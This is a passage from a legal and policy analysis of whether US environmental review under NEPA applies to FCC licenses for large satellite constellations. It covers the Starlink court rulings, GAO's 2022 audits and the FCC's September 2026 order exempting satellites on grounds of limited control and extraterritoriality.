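DarkSky also argued that the FCC should not have counted SpaceX's efforts to dim its satellites, and that the need for such efforts showed that the effects were significant. The court disagreed on both points. An agency may consider measures that reduce a harm when it decides whether the harm is significant. If attaching conditions to a license triggered a study, agencies would have a reason to leave the conditions out. The FCC could cite SpaceX's changes to the satellites' hardware and software to make them dimmer, its work with NASA and the National Science Foundation, and its tracking system, which helped astronomers avoid the satellites. The new satellites would also fly lower than the earlier ones, which reduces reflections at night.

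The last argument was about rocket launches. FCC rule 1.1311(e) allows an applicant to skip an environmental assessment if another agency "has assumed responsibility" for judging the effects. The FAA had already done a programmatic assessment of SpaceX's launches and found no significant impact. DarkSky objected that the FAA had never taken responsibility for reviewing the satellite license. The court called this reading of the rule "overly literal", because the FCC had used the FAA's work only for the launches.

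The 2024 decision is hard to square with the 2008 one. The FCC had to do an assessment in the bird case because scientists disagreed about the harm, but in the Starlink case the court let it discount a report partly because the report stressed how much was unknown. Rao did not discuss the earlier case in the NEPA section of the opinion. The difference may be that the FCC had demanded proof of harm in the bird case, while in the Starlink case it weighed the evidence and made its own finding. If so, the FCC can avoid an assessment by choosing the studies it finds more persuasive and explaining the choice, which would make the "may" standard much weaker than it seemed in 2008.

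### From 7,500 satellites to a million

In the 2024 decision, the court reviewed whether the FCC's environmental conclusions were reasonable and made no scientific findings of its own. It held that the FCC had reasonably concluded, from the evidence it had in 2022, that material from launching and reentering 7,500 satellites would not significantly affect the atmosphere. It also held that the FCC could reasonably expect its conditions and SpaceX's measures to prevent significant effects from light. The court did not hold that light pollution from satellites is harmless or that NEPA can't cover it. Rao wrote that "there may still be effects" from the satellites.

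The court did not address several larger questions. It applied the 1986 exclusion without asking whether the original finding still made sense for constellations. It described the exceptions in the FCC's rules as "not relevant here" without considering whether satellites could fall under those for protected species or religious sites. It did not discuss the combined effects of several companies' constellations. It also did not decide whether a satellite license is a major federal action or whether effects from orbit count as extraterritorial. The FCC had issued the license before Congress added those definitions to NEPA in 2023.

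Some of the court's reasoning would apply to a constellation of any size. DarkSky's members could sue over a million satellites on the same grounds as over 7,500, with a stronger claim of harm. The FCC could again rely on license conditions and on another agency's review of launches. To support counting those conditions, the court cited a regulation that the Council on Environmental Quality rescinded in 2025, but it also cited one of its own earlier decisions. Judges would probably be at least as deferential as in 2024, because the Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* decision requires courts to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases.

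The FCC's 2022 factual findings covered 7,500 satellites and do not carry over to a constellation of a million, which is 133 times as large. The agency itself discounted a report for covering four times as many satellites as were at issue, so it could hardly cite findings about 7,500 as evidence about a million. With the five-year lifespan that DarkSky assumed, 7,500 satellites would produce about 1,500 reentries a year, while a million would produce 200,000.

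The FCC would also have to revise its reasons for discounting concerns about reflected light. It had counted the lower orbits of Starlink's second generation in its favor, but SpaceX asked to put its data centers as high as 2,000 kilometers, and higher satellites stay in sunlight for longer after dusk. The second-generation license also relied on design changes that SpaceX was already making, while the data-center application described none, as the petitioners complained. The FAA's earlier assessment could support a new license only if it covered the rockets and the number of launches that a million satellites would require.

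Under the old rules, the FCC might still have been able to license the constellation lawfully without an assessment. It would have needed evidence about reentries on that scale and a credible plan for keeping the satellites dim, and it would have had to explain why neither the reentries nor the satellites' brightness posed a realistic chance of significant harm.

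## What government auditors and scholars found wrong with the exclusion

In 2020 a law student asked whether the 1986 exclusion suited satellite constellations, a question that the courts in the Starlink cases never considered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, took up the same question in 2022.

### A student's case against the exclusion

*The Fault in Our Stars*, a 2020 article in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment and Technology Law*, argued that the FCC was violating NEPA by licensing commercial satellites without environmental review. Ryan, who wrote it as a law student at Vanderbilt, predicted that a court would probably strike down the exclusion because it was not specific enough. The exclusion covered nearly everything the FCC did, so it was hard to point to any finding specifically about satellites. Ryan also argued that satellites were likely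 to have effects that NEPA covers, such as changes to the night sky and pollution from toxic components.

The article proposed that the FCC adopt the method NASA uses to review its own satellite projects. The FCC would assess commonly used satellite components once, and later projects using them would not need their own assessments. This would have spared most companies a study. The approach could work well for a toxic propellant, whose hazards are much the same on any satellite, but it would do less about light pollution, which depends heavily on how many satellites there are and where they orbit.

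Dinah Bear, the former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, objected in the FCC's 2025 rulemaking that such a broad exclusion could lead the agency to overlook effects it had never considered. In its draft order of September 2026, the FCC replied that decades of experience had shown its actions to have limited environmental impact. But the figures it cited were for tower registrations, which provide little evidence about satellites.

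TechFreedom (2025), a group that campaigns for light regulation of space, made a stronger argument in its comments to the FCC. It said NEPA does not apply to outer space because space is not part of the biosphere, the places on Earth that can sustain life. If that is right, the FCC never needed an exclusion for satellites, and the exclusion's wording does not matter. The argument is most convincing for harms that stay in orbit, such as collisions between satellites, and less convincing for Ryan's main example, since people look at the night sky from the ground. McKevett (2024), in *Between Sky and Space*, took up a harder case, the stratosphere, which rocket launches and satellite reentries can affect.

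No court has tested Ryan's prediction. According to the journal's site, JETLaw, Viasat used one of the article's arguments in its suit over Starlink. The company lost for lack of standing. The Bulwark's *Rival Wants Regulators to Cripple Elon Musk's Satellite Project* criticized Viasat's tactics, suggesting that it had turned to NEPA because its more conventional objections, about collisions and interference, were making no progress.

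The article had more influence in Congress. A staffer passed it to Senator Tammy Duckworth, according to Scientific American's *Satellite Constellations Could Harm the Environment, New Watchdog Report Says*. Duckworth and Senator Brian Schatz then asked GAO whether the exclusion was still valid and whether the FCC should be allowed to license such large constellations without a NEPA review. GAO responded in November 2022 with an audit of the FCC's procedure, two months after publishing a separate study of the constellations' effects.

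### GAO's survey of the effects

For its September 2022 study, *Large Constellations of Satellites*, GAO reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed officials and companies, and brought 15 experts together for two days. The experts included a SpaceX executive, the head of the European Space Agency's debris office, and several astronomers.

GAO counted almost 5,500 active satellites in spring 2022, up from about 1,400 in 2015. Several experts thought companies could launch another 58,000 by 2030. The four data-center applications of 2026 propose about 20 times that number.

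The study collected projections from published research, including these four:

| Effect | Scenario | Projection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot from rocket engines | Ten times current rocket emissions | The stratosphere warms by 1.5°C, and ozone north of 30°N falls by about 1 percent | No measurements of soot from rockets |
| Metal from reentries | Up to 75,000 more satellites | About seven times as much aluminum as meteoroids bring in | Assumes that satellites are 40 percent aluminum and burn up completely |
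| Falling fragments | 15,968 satellites, with 2,413 reentries a year | A casualty risk of about 1 in 4 | Assumes that the satellites resemble those of an older system, Iridium |
| Streaks in telescope images | About 26,000 satellites | 30 to 40 percent of wide-field survey images compromised in the hours after dusk and before dawn | Simplified assumptions about the constellations and the observations |

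GAO concluded that the size and significance of the atmospheric effects were "poorly understood" and that it was not yet clear whether anyone needed to reduce them. It cited a 2018 World Meteorological Organization assessment, which estimated that rocket launches were reducing total stratospheric ozone by much less than 0.1 percent but acknowledged important gaps in the science. Experts told GAO that they could model reentries more accurately if they knew what the satellites were made of, but companies usually keep this information secret.

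The study was more definite about astronomy. Experts said that no combination of measures would eliminate the effects of reflected light as the number of satellites grew. They recommended, among other measures, keeping satellites below about 600 kilometers, but all four data-center companies have applied for orbits above that.

GAO also pointed out a gap in the rules on falling debris. The FCC's limit on casualty risk, 1 in 10,000, applies to each satellite separately, so the total risk can grow with the size of a constellation. If a million satellites led to 200,000 reentries a year, and each satellite only just met the limit, the expected number of people killed or injured would be 20 a year. The real number could be far lower, because companies can design satellites to burn up completely.

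The study offered policymakers four options: support research, improve data sharing, set standards and regulations, and strengthen leadership. GAO stressed that these were not recommendations. It also warned that stricter rules could lead operators to get licenses in other countries.

### The audit of the FCC's procedure

GAO's *Satellite Licensing* (November 2022) examined how the FCC decides whether a large constellation needs an environmental study. GAO defined "large" as at least 100 working satellites. Its auditors read the FCC's rules and orders, obtained data on applications since 2016, and interviewed officials from the FCC, the Council on Environmental Quality and other agencies, and 12 outside groups and individuals.

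The auditors measured the FCC against two main sources of good practice. In 2010, the Council on Environmental Quality recommended that agencies review their categorical exclusions at least every seven years and publish the process and schedule for doing so. Under the federal government's internal control standards, agencies should also document important decisions.

GAO's first finding was that the FCC had never explained in writing why the exclusion was current and appropriate for large constellations. The FCC had based the 1986 exclusion on experience that could not have included such constellations. FCC officials told the auditors that they were always considering whether the exclusion was appropriate. When GAO asked for documents, the officials pointed to six rulemakings in which the FCC had revised parts of the exclusion. All six dealt with effects on the Earth's surface, such as towers'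 effects on migratory birds.

The council's regulations offered a possible defense, since they had stated in 2020 that all existing exclusions were consistent with its rules, but GAO did not consider this conclusive. The council had included the statement so that agencies could keep using their exclusions while they updated their other procedures, and it still recommended periodic reviews.

The auditors also found that the FCC had no schedule for reviewing the exclusion, and no guidance on what counts as an extraordinary circumstance beyond the exceptions listed in its rules. The FCC received 24 applications for large constellations between 2016 and October 2021. None of the applicants reported a significant environmental effect, and the FCC did not require an assessment from any of them.

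FCC officials said staff relied on the rules, a checklist, professional judgment and past decisions. GAO replied that the checklist only restated the rules, and that unwritten judgment could lead staff to treat similar cases differently. Other agencies had put more of their criteria in writing; the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, for example, listed "highly controversial environmental effects" among its extraordinary circumstances. If the FCC had done the same, it might have found it harder to dismiss objections to Starlink without an assessment.

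The audit also described how the FAA and the FCC divided responsibility for reentries. FAA officials said they had no jurisdiction over a satellite once the rocket had released it, so they did not examine the debris or emissions from its reentry. That left the FCC, which looked mainly at the danger to people on the ground. In 2021, it had refused to require an assessment of reentry debris from Starlink, reasoning that the satellites would burn up in the atmosphere. Burning up protects people below but releases the metal particles that GAO had discussed in September.

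### The recommendations and their limits

GAO recommended that the FCC:

1. review whether licensing large constellations normally has no significant environmental effects, and document its decision;
2. set a timeframe and process for periodically reviewing its categorical exclusion, and publish both on its website;
3. identify the factors it will consider when deciding whether a large constellation presents an extraordinary circumstance, and make them public.

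GAO did not find that the FCC had broken the law. The seven-year interval was the council's recommendation, not a legal deadline. GAO says in a footnote that its audit does not determine whether the effects "must be considered under NEPA or may be significant", and the September study has a similar disclaimer. GAO therefore left open the senators' question of whether the FCC should license so many satellites without a review.

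Opponents of the data-center licenses can cite the audit as good evidence that the FCC never checked whether its 1986 assumption held for constellations, but not as evidence that the assumption is false. The FCC could have carried out the first recommendation and still concluded that the exclusion was appropriate.

### Four years of waiting

In its comments on the draft audit, the FCC agreed with all three recommendations. Then-chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the first and third raised a "new and novel issue", the application of NEPA to activities mainly in outer space (FCC, 2023). The FCC expected to review its rules, including the question of large constellations, once the council had finished revising its own regulations. On the second recommendation, it expected only to consider "whether to establish" a schedule.

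The FCC still had not acted by October 2024, when Communications Daily published *Despite Some Progress, FCC Environmental Review of Satellite Systems Not Expected Soon*. The consumer advocacy group U.S. PIRG had contacted the agency about the issue and had heard nothing since. Four months later, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations. In August 2025, the FCC opened a rulemaking and asked whether to keep the broad exclusion and how to update the list of extraordinary circumstances.

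In October 2026, GAO's web page still listed all three recommendations as open. According to the latest status notes, from June and July, the FCC was considering comments and had "no set timeline". The notes predate the FCC's September order, so they do not show what GAO thinks of it.

### Does the September 2026 order answer GAO?

GAO's first recommendation called for a review of whether large constellations normally harm the environment. The FCC's draft order made this criticism moot without really answering it. The draft placed space operations outside NEPA, so the agency no longer had to decide whether constellations belonged in a categorical exclusion.

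The FCC had some justification for first asking whether NEPA applied, because it had left that question open in 2021, when it assumed "out of an abundance of caution" that NEPA might apply to Starlink. The order also addresses part of GAO's complaint by giving the public a written reason for the lack of review. But it is not the review that Rosenworcel had told Congress to expect. The FCC's reason is that the effects fall outside US jurisdiction and that it has too little control over the satellites. The draft dismissed concerns about the atmosphere as "vague and attenuated", and its discussion of space operations does not weigh the scientific studies that GAO had collected.

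In its draft, the FCC also rejected the third recommendation, DarkSky's request that it add reflective satellites to its list of extraordinary circumstances. It reasoned that satellite deployments are not major federal actions.

The second recommendation still matters because the FCC kept the broad exclusion for other actions, such as registering tall towers. The draft cites 40 years of experience to justify that choice but sets no schedule for reviewing it. GAO may need a new standard for judging this, since the council replaced its 2010 guidance in April 2026. Under the draft, companies registering towers must certify that no listed extraordinary circumstance is present, and applicants must generally keep their checklists for six years. These changes improve documentation, as GAO advised, but do not affect satellites, the main subject of the audit.

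GAO's criticism would become relevant again if a court rejected both of the FCC's reasons for placing satellites outside NEPA. Satellite licenses would then presumably fall back under the general exclusion, which the draft reworded to cover any major federal action not on the list of exceptions. The FCC would again rely on its 1986 judgment, still without a finding about large constellations years after it agreed to review the question.

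## Is a satellite license a major federal action?

The FCC decided in September 2026 that licensing a satellite is not a major federal action, so NEPA's duty to study environmental effects does not apply. The decision ended a rulemaking that started with cell towers.

### The rulemaking

In March 2025, CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to declare that most cell sites are not major federal actions. The exceptions would be sites that need federal registration, mainly towers over 200 feet tall or near an airport. The FCC responded on August 7 with a much broader proposal, which also raised the question of satellites. The FCC (2025) announced that all three commissioners voted for it. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among them, said the goals of NEPA matter and added, "Know that I am paying close attention," according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Unanimously Votes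 to Narrow Environmental Review Rules Under Amended NEPA*.

Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review* reports that eight operators, including Iridium and SES, jointly asked the FCC to exempt satellites from NEPA review, and that SpaceX and Amazon filed their own comments in favor. The attorneys general of 15 states and the District of Columbia opposed weaker reviews, as did DarkSky, PEER and several astronomers' organizations. Viasat, which had sued over Starlink, wrote to the FCC about satellites brightening the night sky.

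Most of the rulemaking was still about towers. The FCC justified it with an industry study estimating that mobile phone companies would spend more than $2.2 billion over ten years complying with the old environmental rules. The FCC gave no comparable figure for satellites. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, praised the outcome for freeing the communications and space sectors from "dubious and drawn-out reviews". That may describe the reviews of some towers, but the FCC had not required an assessment for any of the 24 large-constellation applications that GAO counted, so the main benefit for satellite companies was protection from petitions and lawsuits.

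The FCC (2026) put the order on its agenda and published a draft on September 9, noting that the contents were "subject to change". It voted on September 30. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*, reported the vote mainly as news for wireless companies. The FCC reasoning described here comes from the September 9 draft.

### What changes outside NEPA

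The FCC wrote that it had historically "presumed, without any analysis" that many of its activities were major federal actions, and had then excluded them from detailed review. Under the new rules, it first decides whether an action is a major federal action, and considers whether the categorical exclusion applies only if it is.

Suppose DarkSky obtained new measurements showing that one company's satellites disoriented migrating birds. Under the old rules, it could have filed a petition under section 1.1307(c), and FCC staff would have had to decide whether the satellites might have a significant effect. Opponents could also sue, as Pirate Wires noted before the vote. Under the new rules, the staff can answer that the license is not a major federal action, and NEPA would not require them to consider the measurements. DarkSky could still sue, but it would first have to show that the FCC was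 wrong to exclude satellites from NEPA.

The FCC also made the petition procedure harder to use for the actions that remain under NEPA. A petitioner must now supply "specific detailed evidence" that an action is likely to have a reasonably foreseeable significant effect. Before, it had to show only that the action "may" have one. A petition can be up to five pages long, plus 15 pages of supporting documents, unless the staff allow more in a complex case. The FCC also deleted section 1.1307(d), which had let its staff order an assessment on their own initiative.

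If a court brought satellites back under NEPA, these changes could affect them too. The FCC wrote that each of its new rules should survive even if a court strikes down another. Opponents of a constellation could therefore win back the right to petition and then face a stricter test than the one that helped the American Bird Conservancy in 2008.

The FCC could have left open whether satellite licenses are major federal actions, as it did for undersea cable landing licenses. For cables, it kept a license condition in case an outsider's petition showed that a cable needed review. It also acknowledged that the Endangered Species Act, which has its own consultation requirement, applies to FCC actions whether or not they are major federal actions under NEPA.

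### The 2023 definition

Since 2023, NEPA has defined a major federal action as "an action that the agency carrying out such action determines is subject to substantial ...". For decades, the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations used a broader definition, which covered actions "potentially subject to Federal control and responsibility". The council dropped "potentially" in 2020, and in 2023 Congress added "substantial" and left the determination to the agency. The FCC reasonably infers from the change that Congress wanted NEPA to cover less.

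The meaning of "action" is less clear. If the action is the FCC's decision to grant a license, federal control is complete, since nobody else can make that decision. If the action is the constellation, a private company does most of the work and the FCC's control is partial. The FCC acknowledged this ambiguity when it discussed cell towers and said that control was the issue either way. But for satellites, it asked only whether a license gives it control over the company's "subsequent" deployments, which is the reading that favors an exemption.

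Other parts of the definition suggest that a licensing decision can itself be an action. Congress expressly excluded agency decisions that involve no discretion, and that exclusion would have little purpose if permits for private projects were already outside the act.

The FCC also relies on the lack of federal funding. NEPA's definition of a major federal action excludes a "non-Federal action" with "no or minimal Federal funding". In September 2025, in a dispute over a detention center that Florida had built in the Everglades, the federal appeals court in Atlanta said that a lack of either federal funding or federal control is enough to take a project outside the definition. The FCC applies that reasoning to satellites as well as towers. Companies are paying for the data-center constellations themselves, so the lack of federal funding could be enough to exclude them, regardless of federal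 control.

Taken that far, however, the argument would exempt nearly every privately funded mine, pipeline or power plant that needs a federal permit. Congress does not seem to have intended this, since in 2025 it amended NEPA to let project sponsors pay a fee for faster reviews. The argument also works only if the relevant action is the company's project rather than the FCC's license.

### The FCC's argument about control

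The FCC gives two independent reasons for its position, one territorial and the other based on its lack of control over the satellites. Only the second bears on the main definition of "major federal action."

Under the Communications Act, a license is permission to operate radio equipment. When the FCC assigns frequencies, it also specifies a satellite's orbital location and some of its technical and operating characteristics. The company decides the rest. It designs the satellites and, according to the FCC, "designs, controls, and executes its own plan for post mission disposal". Many of the harms that critics describe, such as light pollution, depend on how a company builds its satellites, which the FCC says it does not control.

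The FCC also argues that NEPA cannot give it powers that Congress has not. It says it has no "express authority" over environmental problems caused by light, such as satellites brightening the night sky, as opposed to radio waves. As precedent, it cites a 1972 case in which a federal appeals court held that the FCC had no authority over the construction of the Sears Tower in Chicago, even though the building interfered with television broadcasts. Unlike SpaceX's satellites, however, the tower did not need an FCC license.

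Business groups supported the argument about control. In an October letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order*, Neal (2026) described the FCC's role in satellite licensing as "appropriately limited to communications-related functions". TechFreedom called the FCC's environmental review of satellites "at most, a backstop to the FAA", which it considers the right agency to study the effects of launches and reentries.

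The FAA does not cover all of those effects. In its draft, the FCC says the FAA's authority extends to launches and "controlled, non-destructive re-entries". A data-center satellite that burns up at the end of its life makes a destructive reentry, and FAA officials had told GAO that such reentries were outside their jurisdiction. If the FCC has no NEPA duty either, no agency has to study the metal that these satellites leave in the atmosphere.

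### Satellites compared with cell towers

The FCC wrote that its role in satellite deployments is "similar" to its role in licensing on the ground, which it had analyzed at much greater length. But the facts that support its case for towers mostly do not apply to satellites.

| The FCC's point about towers | The situation for a constellation |
|---|---|
| Specialist companies own most towers, and license holders rent space on them | The license holder normally owns and operates the satellites |
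| License holders can often meet their service deadlines by putting antennas on existing structures | The company has to launch satellites to meet its deadlines |
| State and local governments decide where towers go | The FCC approves the orbits, and state and local governments have no part in it |
| If the FCC revokes a license, the tower can stay up | The satellite can stay up too, but its operator may no longer contact it by radio |

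According to the FCC, large infrastructure companies owned about 80,800 registered antenna structures in June 2026, while large service providers owned about 21,900. A phone company's license therefore often has no direct connection to the construction of a particular tower. SpaceX's license, by contrast, authorizes SpaceX to deploy its own satellites in orbits the FCC has approved.

Opponents also point out that no commercial satellite can operate without the FCC's permission. The FCC does not license the Defense Department's own satellites, but companies that sell satellite services to the military do need a license (Breaking Defense, 2026). The FCC reasonably responds by quoting a 2025 decision in which a federal court in Maine said control means "something more than the power to grant or withhold a permit", since otherwise every project with a federal permit would come under NEPA.

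The older cases the FCC cites are easier to distinguish. In a 1989 case, the Army Corps of Engineers had authority over only a narrow part of a private golf course. In a 2015 case, federal agencies had to approve parts of a nearly 600-mile oil pipeline, and the court did not make them study the whole pipeline. A satellite license covers every satellite in the system, so the FCC's role is broader than the agencies' roles in those cases. That does not prove that the FCC's control is substantial, but the FCC can do more than refuse the license.

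### Debris, disposal and brightness

The FCC regulates what happens to satellites when they wear out. Applicants for low orbits must say whether they expect any part of a satellite to survive an uncontrolled reentry. If they can't certify that the satellite will burn up completely, the risk of a human casualty must not exceed 1 in 10,000. These rules can affect a satellite's design, including its materials, and the FCC can refuse a license to a company that does not comply.

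The FCC responds that its debris rules have a communications purpose, because debris could make satellite service more expensive, less reliable and less safe. It also says it has never had to do a NEPA analysis for them. That purpose explains where the FCC's authority comes from, but not why the authority doesn't count as control. By limiting the danger to people on the ground, the FCC has some control over what lands there, even if the operator chooses how to meet the limit.

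In the Chamber of Commerce's letter, Neal argued that satellites fall outside NEPA because the FCC's role is limited, but also assured readers that the order does not end oversight and that the debris rules "remain fully in place." Both statements can be true if the oversight is less than substantial. However, the more supporters of the order rely on the remaining rules, the harder it is for them to argue that the FCC controls very little.

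Brightness is a weaker example of control because the FCC has no general limit on how bright a satellite may be. But the FCC did consider SpaceX's efforts to dim its satellites when it licensed the second generation of Starlink. A footnote in the September draft also says that the FCC has evaluated the effects of proposed satellites case by case and "required applicants to address any such effects" in the public interest. This is hard to reconcile with the FCC's claim that the satellites' physical design is outside its control.

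The FCC could reply that companies offer most of these measures voluntarily, or that it acted under its general public-interest power without any specific authority over light. If so, its power over brightness may be limited, and a court would have to decide whether that power is "substantial". The answer could differ by harm, because the FCC has detailed rules on falling debris but none on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere.

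### Why tall towers keep their reviews

The same order keeps environmental review for towers that must register with the FCC. The FCC does not build or pay for these towers, and it relies on the FAA to decide whether they endanger aircraft. Private companies choose the sites. An electric utilities' group used these facts to argue that registration is a formality and should be excluded from NEPA too. AT&T disagreed, telling the FCC that the agency had "significant control and responsibility" over registrations, and PEER pointed out that construction cannot begin without registration.

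The FCC kept the reviews but avoided a clear ruling on whether registration is a major federal action. It said it had authority under the Communications Act to require the reviews "regardless" of the answer. But it treats some registrations as major federal actions elsewhere in the draft, including in a footnote about small cells.

The FCC justifies treating towers differently from satellites by citing Section 303(q) of the Communications Act, which lets it require paint and lights on a tower that may be a "menace to air navigation" and, in some cases, order the owner to take the tower down. The FCC says that tower registration is therefore "not merely a ministerial approval of private construction". Congress has not passed a similar provision telling the FCC to remove dangerous satellites, so the two programs do differ in law.

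The FCC's power over towers under Section 303(q) is a less convincing reason for studying the environmental effects of towers and not satellites. That section is about aircraft safety, but the FCC uses tower registration to review effects on wetlands, wildlife and endangered species. If its power over paint and lights can support that review, the FCC needs to explain why its power over orbits and disposal cannot. The explanation may be that satellites have no effects inside the United States, but that is the FCC's territorial argument and does not support its argument about control.

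The FCC also kept its limits on human exposure to radio waves. A transmitter that exceeds them still needs an environmental assessment, even if it is not part of a major federal action, because the FCC has separate authority over radio emissions. So the FCC can require an environmental study outside NEPA when it believes the Communications Act allows one, but it does not believe the Act allows one for reflected sunlight.

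### The July 2026 licensing overhaul

Two months before the NEPA vote, the FCC narrowed its own review of satellite applications by adopting Part 100, new licensing rules that set fixed criteria for the public interest. According to the FCC, all three commissioners approved the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* describes two licensing pathways for non-geostationary systems, the category that includes the proposed data-center constellations.

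Members of Congress had pressed the FCC on its authority. Leaders of the House Science Committee objected in 2022 that Congress had never clearly given the agency power over orbital debris, and the committee's chair wrote again in February 2026 about the proposed overhaul. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr replied on July 31 that the agency had revised the order to set out the legal limits of its public-interest review. He called the revision "a marked change from the original draft".

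These limits help the FCC's case under NEPA. An agency that may consider only a few questions has less control over the outcome, and if an application meets every fixed criterion, the FCC might argue that it has no discretion to refuse. But the FCC wrote the criteria itself, under a statute that still requires it to decide whether a license serves the public interest. It also kept the option of a closer review, and a constellation of a million satellites is an obvious candidate for one. Part 100 also increases the FCC's control in one respect, by requiring operators to share data on where their satellites are.

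The exemption is in section 1.1302 of the FCC's general environmental rules, so it does not depend on which licensing rules apply to a constellation. The FCC mentions the new Part 100 licensing rules in the draft only to bring them into line with the NEPA changes, and notes that they had not yet taken effect. It does not cite them in its argument about satellites and control.

### The FAA case

The petitioners cite *Center for Biological Diversity v. FAA* to show that a space license is a major federal action. In that case, environmental groups challenged the FAA's approval of SpaceX's Starship launches from Boca Chica, Texas, because the agency had prepared an environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement. Judge Carl Nichols ruled against the groups in September 2025, finding the assessment adequate.

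The petitioners can still quote the court's description of a license as a major federal action, but it is not strong support. The FAA had already done a NEPA review, so the two sides disputed the quality of that review, not whether NEPA applied. Congress has also explicitly made the FAA responsible for protecting public safety and property when it licenses launches, which makes substantial federal control easier to find there than at the FCC. And because the decision came from a district court, it does not bind other judges.

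Launching a satellite is as much a private project as operating one. SpaceX designs, pays for and flies its own rockets, yet the FAA studies the environmental effects of licensing them. Private design and ownership are therefore not enough to show that a licensing agency lacks control.

### How closely a court would look

The FCC's best defense may be the word "determines" in the 2023 definition. The FCC argues that if an agency reasonably determines that its control is not substantial, "that is the end of the matter". In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but it also recognized that Congress can leave some decisions to an agency. The 2023 definition seems to leave this decision to the agency, so a court would probably ask whether the FCC's determination was reasonable rather than decide for itself how much control the agency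 has.

The FCC would still have to give reasons that fit its own practice. The most obvious problems are its treatment of tall towers and its record of asking satellite companies to reduce harmful effects. Its change of position is a smaller problem because in 2021 it only assumed that NEPA might apply to Starlink, so it has no earlier finding to explain. Opponents also cite *United Keetoowah*, the 2019 decision on small cells, but the FCC correctly responds that the court did not decide what counts as a major federal action.

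The FCC says its discretion does not allow it to treat an action as a major federal action if doing so would exceed its authority. A future commission that wanted to restore environmental review for satellites would therefore have to change its view of how much control is "substantial" and also explain why the FCC has legal power over the effects it wants to study.

The opponents have a good case that the FCC's reasoning about control is inconsistent, especially on debris. That would not be enough to overturn the exemption, because the FCC also argued, as an alternative ground, that the effects of satellites fall entirely outside US jurisdiction. A court that accepted that argument could uphold the exemption even if it found the FCC's control substantial.

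## Do effects from orbit fall outside US jurisdiction?

Since 2023, NEPA's definition of a major federal action has excluded "extraterritorial" decisions, which Congress defined as those "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". This exclusion is the first reason the FCC gives for exempting satellites from review.

The exclusion depends on where a satellite's effects are, not where the satellite is. A satellite 600 kilometers up is outside US territory, but someone in Montana may be able to see it. The dispute is about the meaning of "jurisdiction", "effects" and "entirely". If "jurisdiction" means territory, a harm that stays in orbit falls outside it. If "effects" means only the direct results of a license, some harms on the ground may not count either. Because the effects must be "entirely" outside US jurisdiction, a single harm inside the United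 States defeats the exclusion if it counts as an effect.

A court would probably interpret these words for itself. Congress let agencies determine whether their control over a project is substantial, but this exclusion has no similar wording. The FCC could still expect deference on factual questions, such as how much debris is likely to reach the ground.

### What commenters told the FCC

In its August 2025 proposal, the FCC asked whether any space operations take place within US jurisdiction and invited commenters to specify the effects they had in mind.

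Satellite companies called their projects "inherently extraterritorial" (Cole, 2025, *Satellite Biz Bristles At Idea Of Tougher FCC Enviro Oversight*). The Commercial Space Federation, an industry group, said any effects of satellite licensing and operations occur in space, which it did not consider part of the "human environment" that NEPA protects.

TechFreedom (2025) went further and argued that NEPA had never applied to space, even before the 2023 amendments. Courts presume that a federal law applies only within US territory unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress has done so for space in criminal law and patent law, but not in NEPA. It passed NEPA a few months after the first Moon landing and two years after the Senate had debated and ratified the Outer Space Treaty, so the omission was unlikely to be an oversight. TechFreedom also warned that reviews would lead satellite companies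 to get their licenses in other countries and launch the satellites anyway.

These are good reasons to doubt that NEPA protects the Moon. They are weaker against a claim about harm in Montana, because requiring a US agency to study effects inside the country doesn't apply US law abroad. TechFreedom's preference for leaving reentries to the FAA concerns which agency should study the effect and doesn't show that the effect is outside US jurisdiction.

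DarkSky told the FCC that launches and reentries affect the atmosphere over the United States and that satellites brighten its night sky. The American Astronomical Society, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said the proposal ignored "substantial, well-documented effects" within the country and that debris from uncontrolled reentries could land on US soil. The state attorneys general raised the same kinds of harm, along with congestion in orbit. They also argued that the FCC had to give the public another notice before adopting a rule, because it had published broad questions without the text of one.

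### The FCC's reasoning and the replies to it

The FCC built its argument in four steps, which it set out in the September 2026 draft order.

The FCC began by equating jurisdiction with territory. It said that US jurisdiction extends "only to territories where the United States is sovereign", and that the country is not sovereign in space, where other nations can operate without its approval. This passage follows TechFreedom's comments almost word for word. TechFreedom's best precedent was *Argentine Republic v. Amerada Hess Shipping*, a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court held that a law covering "waters" that were "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" did not cover the high seas. But that law also used the word "territory", which does not appear in NEPA's exclusion.

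DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility objected in July that the FCC could not regulate projects outside US jurisdiction. They were using "jurisdiction" in another common sense, to mean legal authority. A country has authority over its own ships, for example, wherever they sail. But the exclusion depends on where effects are "located", which suggests a place, so the FCC probably has the better reading on this point.

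The FCC then turned to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose Article II bars any country from claiming sovereignty over outer space. Commenters including the Secure World Foundation, which works on space policy, pointed to the treaty's other provisions. Under Article VIII, countries "retain jurisdiction and control" over the objects they launch, and under Article VI they bear international responsibility for what their companies do in space. The FCC answered that keeping jurisdiction over a satellite does not turn the space around it into US territory.

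That answer is correct, but it does not fully resolve the question raised by Article VIII, which uses the word "jurisdiction", as NEPA's exclusion does. Congress also applied the word to space objects in the patent statute that TechFreedom cited as a model, which covers inventions on a space object "under the jurisdiction or control of the United States". So there is some basis for saying that damage to an American satellite occurs within US jurisdiction, though damage to the orbit itself would still be outside it.

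The treaty helps the FCC only with harms that stay in space, because harms on US soil are within US jurisdiction. To exclude those, the FCC needed to argue that they are too remote from its decision.

It did this by looking at the "immediate effect" of a license. It said, borrowing a sentence from SpaceX's comments, that this effect is on the operation of satellites in space. It also quoted a federal district court in Kansas, which wrote in 2025 that the scope of a major federal action "stops where the federal control stops" and does not extend to "second and third order effects".

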